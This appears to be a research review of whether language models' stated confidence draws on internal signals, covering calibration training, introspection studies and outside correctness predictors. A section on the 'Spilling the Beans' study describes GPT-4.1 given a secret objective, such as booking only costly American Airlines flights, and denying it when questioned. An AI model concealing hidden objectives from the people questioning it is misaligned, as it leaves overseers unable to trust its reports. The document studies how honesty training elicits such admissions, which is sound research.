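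By the standard applied to models, human confidence therefore also reflects something other than correctness. Like agreement among a model's repeated answers, it is a poor guide to correctness when the errors all point in one direction. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues argue that their results for models fit the second-order account that Fleming and Daw proposed in 2017, in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of a choice.

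It is also unclear whether people would do better on Kumaran's test. Human confidence predicts later changes of mind, but Kumaran notes that studies of people haven't typically checked whether it predicts their decisions better than it predicts correctness. The example of the perfectly honest person shows that some gap would be normal.

A volunteer who took the ConfidenceBench test with internet access and one minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105, about as good as the best models' scores. But Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the questions correctly, and the volunteer only 70.5%. If each had stated their overall success rate as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored about 0.14 and the volunteer about 0.21. The volunteer's actual score improved on this baseline by more than Gemini's did, which suggests that the volunteer was better at identifying their own likely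 mistakes. One volunteer is too few to say whether people in general would be.

People's and models' confidence reports are both indirect, so the clearest remaining difference is that models' reports depend more on how someone asks for them. People are not fully consistent either; the intelligence analysts, for example, were overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. But a person who claims to be 90% sure would rarely turn down a bet worth taking at any confidence above 67%, while the small Qwen2.5 models did the equivalent more than a quarter of the time.

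Better models seem to be more stable. When Meyer and colleagues asked two models to rate the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the confidence ratings changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For a user who accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the new wording would have changed the decision on 4–9% of answers. That is a much smaller problem, but it still matters if a developer uses a fixed cut-off to decide which answers a person should check.

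## Whether training ties the report to the internal signal

Before calibration training, models often contain information about their likely mistakes that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Training can make their stated confidence much more accurate, but this doesn't prove that they have started to report that information.

### Two explanations of a successful training run

Training might make a model's stated confidence depend on an internal signal that was already there. Or it might teach the model to predict whether its answer is right from features of the question that anyone can see, such as its topic, its length or how obscure its subject is. An outsider with the model's graded answers could learn to make the same predictions without looking inside the model.

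People use both kinds of information. Someone may doubt a history answer because they are usually bad at history, or because this particular name came to mind slowly.

As in the earlier example of geography and chemistry questions, a model can be well calibrated by stating its success rate for each kind of question. This can also make its discrimination look good. Suppose half of a model's questions are about famous people, and it gets 90% of those right, while the other half are about obscure people, and it gets 40% of those right. If it learns to state "90%" for the first kind and "40%" for the second, its AUROC is 0.77, higher than the 0.69 that RLCR reached on HotpotQA.

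Real datasets offer similar shortcuts. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama-3-8B's success rate on one set of factual questions was close to 0% or 100% in many subject areas. A question with two options is also easier to get right by luck than an open one. Seo, Lee and Yeo argue that many methods for predicting a model's errors rely heavily on such shortcuts and do worse on unfamiliar questions.

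Both explanations predict good calibration on familiar tasks, but they differ in three other situations.

- On unfamiliar tasks, a channel should keep working wherever the internal signal does, while a predictor that has learned success rates by topic should fail on new topics.
- If researchers alter the internal signal and leave the text unchanged, stated confidence should change only if there is a channel.
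- If another model reads the same text and learns from the same grades, it should do as well as a predictor built from visible features, but worse than a channel that carries private information.

### What confidence training changes inside a model

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to state its confidence after answering factual questions. They used the same reward as RLCR.

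Average confidence fell from 87% to 40%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Overconfidence therefore fell from 0.52 to 0.05. The correlation between the model's confidence on a question and its success rate over repeated attempts also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52. Stating 40% every time would have reduced overconfidence by the same amount, but it could not have produced this higher correlation.

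The ECE figures are harder to trust. Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.383 before training, but ECE can't be smaller than the average overconfidence on the same answers, which was 0.52.

Guo and colleagues worked out which confidence figure each layer's activations pointed to, before and after training. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up with high figures. After training, the last layers moved many wrong answers to low figures. The overall arrangement of the activations where the model states its confidence hardly changed, and the model's word choices changed mainly at the confidence figure. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a late step that turns existing information into a number.

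They also trained a version to write a marker whenever it became unsure during its reasoning. This changed the activations in the late layers much more than the confidence training did, although the weights of the two versions changed by similar amounts. So light training alone doesn't explain why the confidence version's activations changed so little.

This is reasonable evidence that the model used information it already had. But even before this training, a model represents a question's topic and how obscure its subject is, so its confidence reports could become more accurate by drawing on these visible features as easily as on an internal signal of doubt.

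Intervening on the activations could separate the two, but the study's only intervention doesn't. Replacing the activations at the confidence figure had almost no effect, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning had a larger one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model assembles its confidence over the whole reasoning, but they call the evidence suggestive because they altered only one position at a time. They also didn't alter a signal known to represent uncertainty.

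### Accurate reports that ignore what they describe

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a genuine self-report must be accurate and must causally depend on the state it describes. It gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to, without examining its own design.

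Fine-tuning can produce reports that meet the first condition and fail the second. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. These quantities are useful for research because experimenters can set them to any value and know exactly what an honest report would be.

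After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. But when the researchers changed a neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information that correlates with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

Altering the model's internal values during training and rewarding it for reporting the altered values largely fixed the problem. The model's reports then followed the changes and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. However, the skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of training.

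Confidence is more complicated than one neuron's activity, and the main experiments used models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Still, the result is a strong warning for confidence training, which normally checks only whether the report is accurate. If bypass is common even for a quantity with one known location, researchers shouldn't assume that an accurate confidence report draws on the internal signal.

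### Teaching a small model how often it is right

Training can also fail to teach any connection between the report and the internal signal. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state a confidence that reflected its results over repeated attempts. Cacioli published the four-step plan before collecting the results.

1. Ask the model 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and count the right answers.
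2. Turn each count into a target confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for ten right.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer, followed by the target confidence.

The attempt failed. The AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The third step had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Nearly all the remaining targets were therefore "95%", and the model learned to output that figure whatever the question.

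In a second run, which wasn't part of the published plan, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions and left the other settings unchanged, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with the targets shuffled scored 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from practising the format alone.

The successful model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so it could separate likelier answers from less likely ones but was still badly calibrated.

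This result could mean that training tied the report to an internal signal, or that the model learned to recognize types of question. A probe of the model before this training had already reached an AUROC of 0.81, so the model had useful internal information to report. But for 85% of the training questions, the model had been right either every time or never, and Cacioli concedes that it may have learned what those two kinds of question look like. The shuffled targets can't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks any link between a question's visible features and its target.

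On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. The improvement transferred somewhat, but far less than might be expected if training had tied the report to a generally useful signal.

### Comparing the trained model with an outsider

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with two kinds of predictor, both trained on answers from the model given the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The first was a classifier, a separate copy of the base model that read the question and the written solution and predicted whether the answer was right. They trained two versions of it with different scoring formulas. The second was a probe that made the same prediction from the answering model's final-layer activations. The table gives the AUROCs.

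| | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar tasks after HotpotQA training | Mathematics | Unfamiliar tasks after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR's stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifiers | 0.65–0.66 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.78 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

On HotpotQA, the better classifier came within 0.03 of RLCR. It read the written solution but couldn't see any of the answering model's activations, so the result gives little reason to think the model has special knowledge of itself. On mathematics, the classifiers did clearly better.

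Nearly equal scores don't prove that the model lacks private information, since two predictors can reach the same score in different ways. The classifier also started as a copy of the same base model, so it probably encoded many of the same facts. The probe's poor result is weak evidence too, because the probe used a simple formula and only one layer.

RLCR's wider lead on unfamiliar tasks seems to fit the channel explanation better. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one model for both jobs may let the confidence report draw on the representations that produced the answer, and that the written analysis of doubts may also help. Their figures favour the second explanation. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.27 for the better classifier. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its score worsened to 0.26, which removed most of the lead. Skipping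 a step that the model had practised may have hurt it for other reasons, but the classifiers never had the chance to write an analysis.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used more independent outside models. They trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate, which makes the comparison less informative.

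Their other results are stronger. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. It predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The version trained on all eight models had about eight times as many graded answers to learn from, so this isn't a pure test of self-knowledge. But it also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, slightly better than a predictor trained specifically on that model (0.88 versus 0.85).

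Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the text to see what the predictors relied on. The question, the chosen answer and the full wording of the response each improved the predictors' accuracy. An outsider can learn which questions are hard, check the answer against its own knowledge, and notice phrasing that tends to go with mistakes.

Such a predictor can work even on unfamiliar tasks. After training on MMLU, it had an AUROC of 0.90 on trivia, the same as a predictor trained on trivia. Its ECE was much worse, at 0.105 compared with 0.023, but a statistical correction using 5% of the trivia data reduced it to 0.031. So good discrimination on a new task is weak evidence that a model's report draws on an internal signal, unless an outside predictor has failed on the same task.

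Models also seem to have no special advantage in reading their own records. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw their own measured history and then predicted how they would behave in various tests. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their actual behavior. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same histories, reached 0.28.

### Looking where two models disagree

These comparisons could miss private information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models both succeed or both fail on 80% of questions. If the outside model has a good private signal about its own chances, that signal will also predict the other model's success most of the time. The outside model will then seem to need no private information to make its predictions.

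In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. They also looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, a model's own activations did better for factual questions, typically by about 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, but gave no advantage for mathematics.

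The advantage on factual questions grew in the deeper layers. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects whether a particular model retrieves a particular fact, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. Similarly, a teacher can often tell which algebra problems a student will find hard, but not which capital cities the student will remember.

Models therefore seem to have a little private information about whether their answers are correct. The estimate may be too low, because these probes read the activations before the model answered, and models seem to evaluate an answer after giving it. The estimate also doesn't show whether confidence training uses this private information. The small estimate and the outsiders' success together suggest that a large share of the improvement from training could come from information available to anyone who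 reads the text.

### Admitting errors and admitting hidden objectives

Training a model to be honest about its answers can also change what it reports about other things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, wrongly in half of the cases, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been right.

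The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to arrange travel for a group of visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, even though those flights cost far more. They instructed the model to keep the objective confidential, and afterwards asked it whether it had hidden goals.

The original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted having one when it did, and almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives found with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

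This is an impressive change in willingness to report, but little evidence of access to internal states. The model only had to repeat a secret objective written in its instructions, whereas a confidence report has to express something that isn't written anywhere.

Li and colleagues also had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks and then questioned the fine-tuned model as if it had done the work. The fine-tuned model still detected the secret objectives far better than the original did, although it recovered fewer details. It couldn't have been relying on a memory of its own internal states during the task, because the original model had done the task.

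Some of the confessions may also have occurred because fine-tuning made the model less likely to follow its standing instructions, which required secrecy. When a user's request conflicted with those instructions, the model followed them 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning.

One result does suggest that the reports are linked to something inside the model. Li and colleagues built a training set from hard questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Training it to say, correctly, that those answers were false mostly removed the carry-over to secret objectives, while training it to say they were true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. So the carry-over depended partly on whether the admissions matched the model's own view, which can't be determined from an answer key.

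This is a reason to be careful about confidence training targets that contradict what a model can tell about itself. But the researchers warn that their method needs a model that can already state its objective, and that the method may not work for objectives acquired in training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method for getting models to report behaviours they learned in training, but does not establish whether the reports are introspection in the strict sense.

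Training can improve models' reports about their learned tendencies. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that researchers had fine-tuned to make choices using random preferences, such as giving a lot of weight to one feature of a product and little to another. Training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation between the models' reported preferences and the ones that guided their choices from about 0.5 to 0.75. But the models might have retrieved stored facts about themselves without monitoring the decision as they made it. A model could learn "I am usually right about geography" in the same way.

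### When the difference matters to a user

Someone who only wants to know which answers to check may not care where the confidence number comes from. A predictor built from visible features can be adequate if the questions resemble those in training and the developer keeps testing the results. It may even be better. When Xiao and colleagues limited the error rate to 5%, their outside predictor allowed 30% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama-3-70B's own output probabilities did.

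The difference matters more when the model changes but the questions stay the same. Suppose a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and its success rate on questions about medicines falls from 80% to 50%. A predictor that has learned to report 80% confidence on these questions will keep doing so. If the report is tied to whether the model retrieved the fact, the reported confidence could fall without new training.

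The tie between the report and the internal signal also matters when a user has to choose between answers that look alike. If a pharmacist has ten answers about drug doses, learning that eight are probably right doesn't tell them which two to look up. When the questions have the same visible features, only information about the particular answers can help.

A channel from the internal signal to the report would give developers more reason to trust confidence reports on problems that nobody can grade, such as a plan whose results will take years to appear. The reports could still be wrong, because the internal signal could be wrong on hard problems too.

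### An experiment that could decide

The studies above each supply part of a good test. Researchers could combine them as follows.

1. Train a model with RLCR and keep a copy from before the training.
2. Train models from other families, with similar accuracy, to predict whether its answers are right. They should get the same questions, written reasoning and grades, and should be allowed to write an analysis first.
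3. Compare their predictions with the trained model's stated confidence on new subjects, looking separately at questions on which the models' own success differs.
4. Disrupt the activations that the model uses to recall certain facts, without changing the questions. Measure its new success rate over many attempts, and see whether its stated confidence falls to match.

The last step needs two controls. A model might lower its confidence after any disturbance, so the researchers should also make equally large changes that don't change its success rate. The disruption might also produce odd-looking answers, so the outside models should judge the new answers too.

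| | If training opened a channel | If training built a predictor from visible features |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects, where the models' success differs | Stated confidence beats the outside models | The outside models do about as well |
| Recall disrupted, questions unchanged | Confidence falls with the success rate | Confidence falls no more than the outside models' estimates |

The result would probably lie somewhere in between. If disruption reduced the success rate from 80% to 40% and stated confidence only from 80% to 70%, while the outside models' estimates stayed at 80%, the report would have reflected a quarter of the drop in success rate. Running the same test on the untrained copy would show how much of that sensitivity existed before training.

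If the link turned out to be weak, researchers could disrupt recall at random during training, the remedy that worked for single neurons. They wouldn't need new targets, because the ordinary RLCR reward would already favour lower confidence whenever the disruption made the model wrong more often. The question's visible features would then no longer be enough to predict the confidence that the reward favours.
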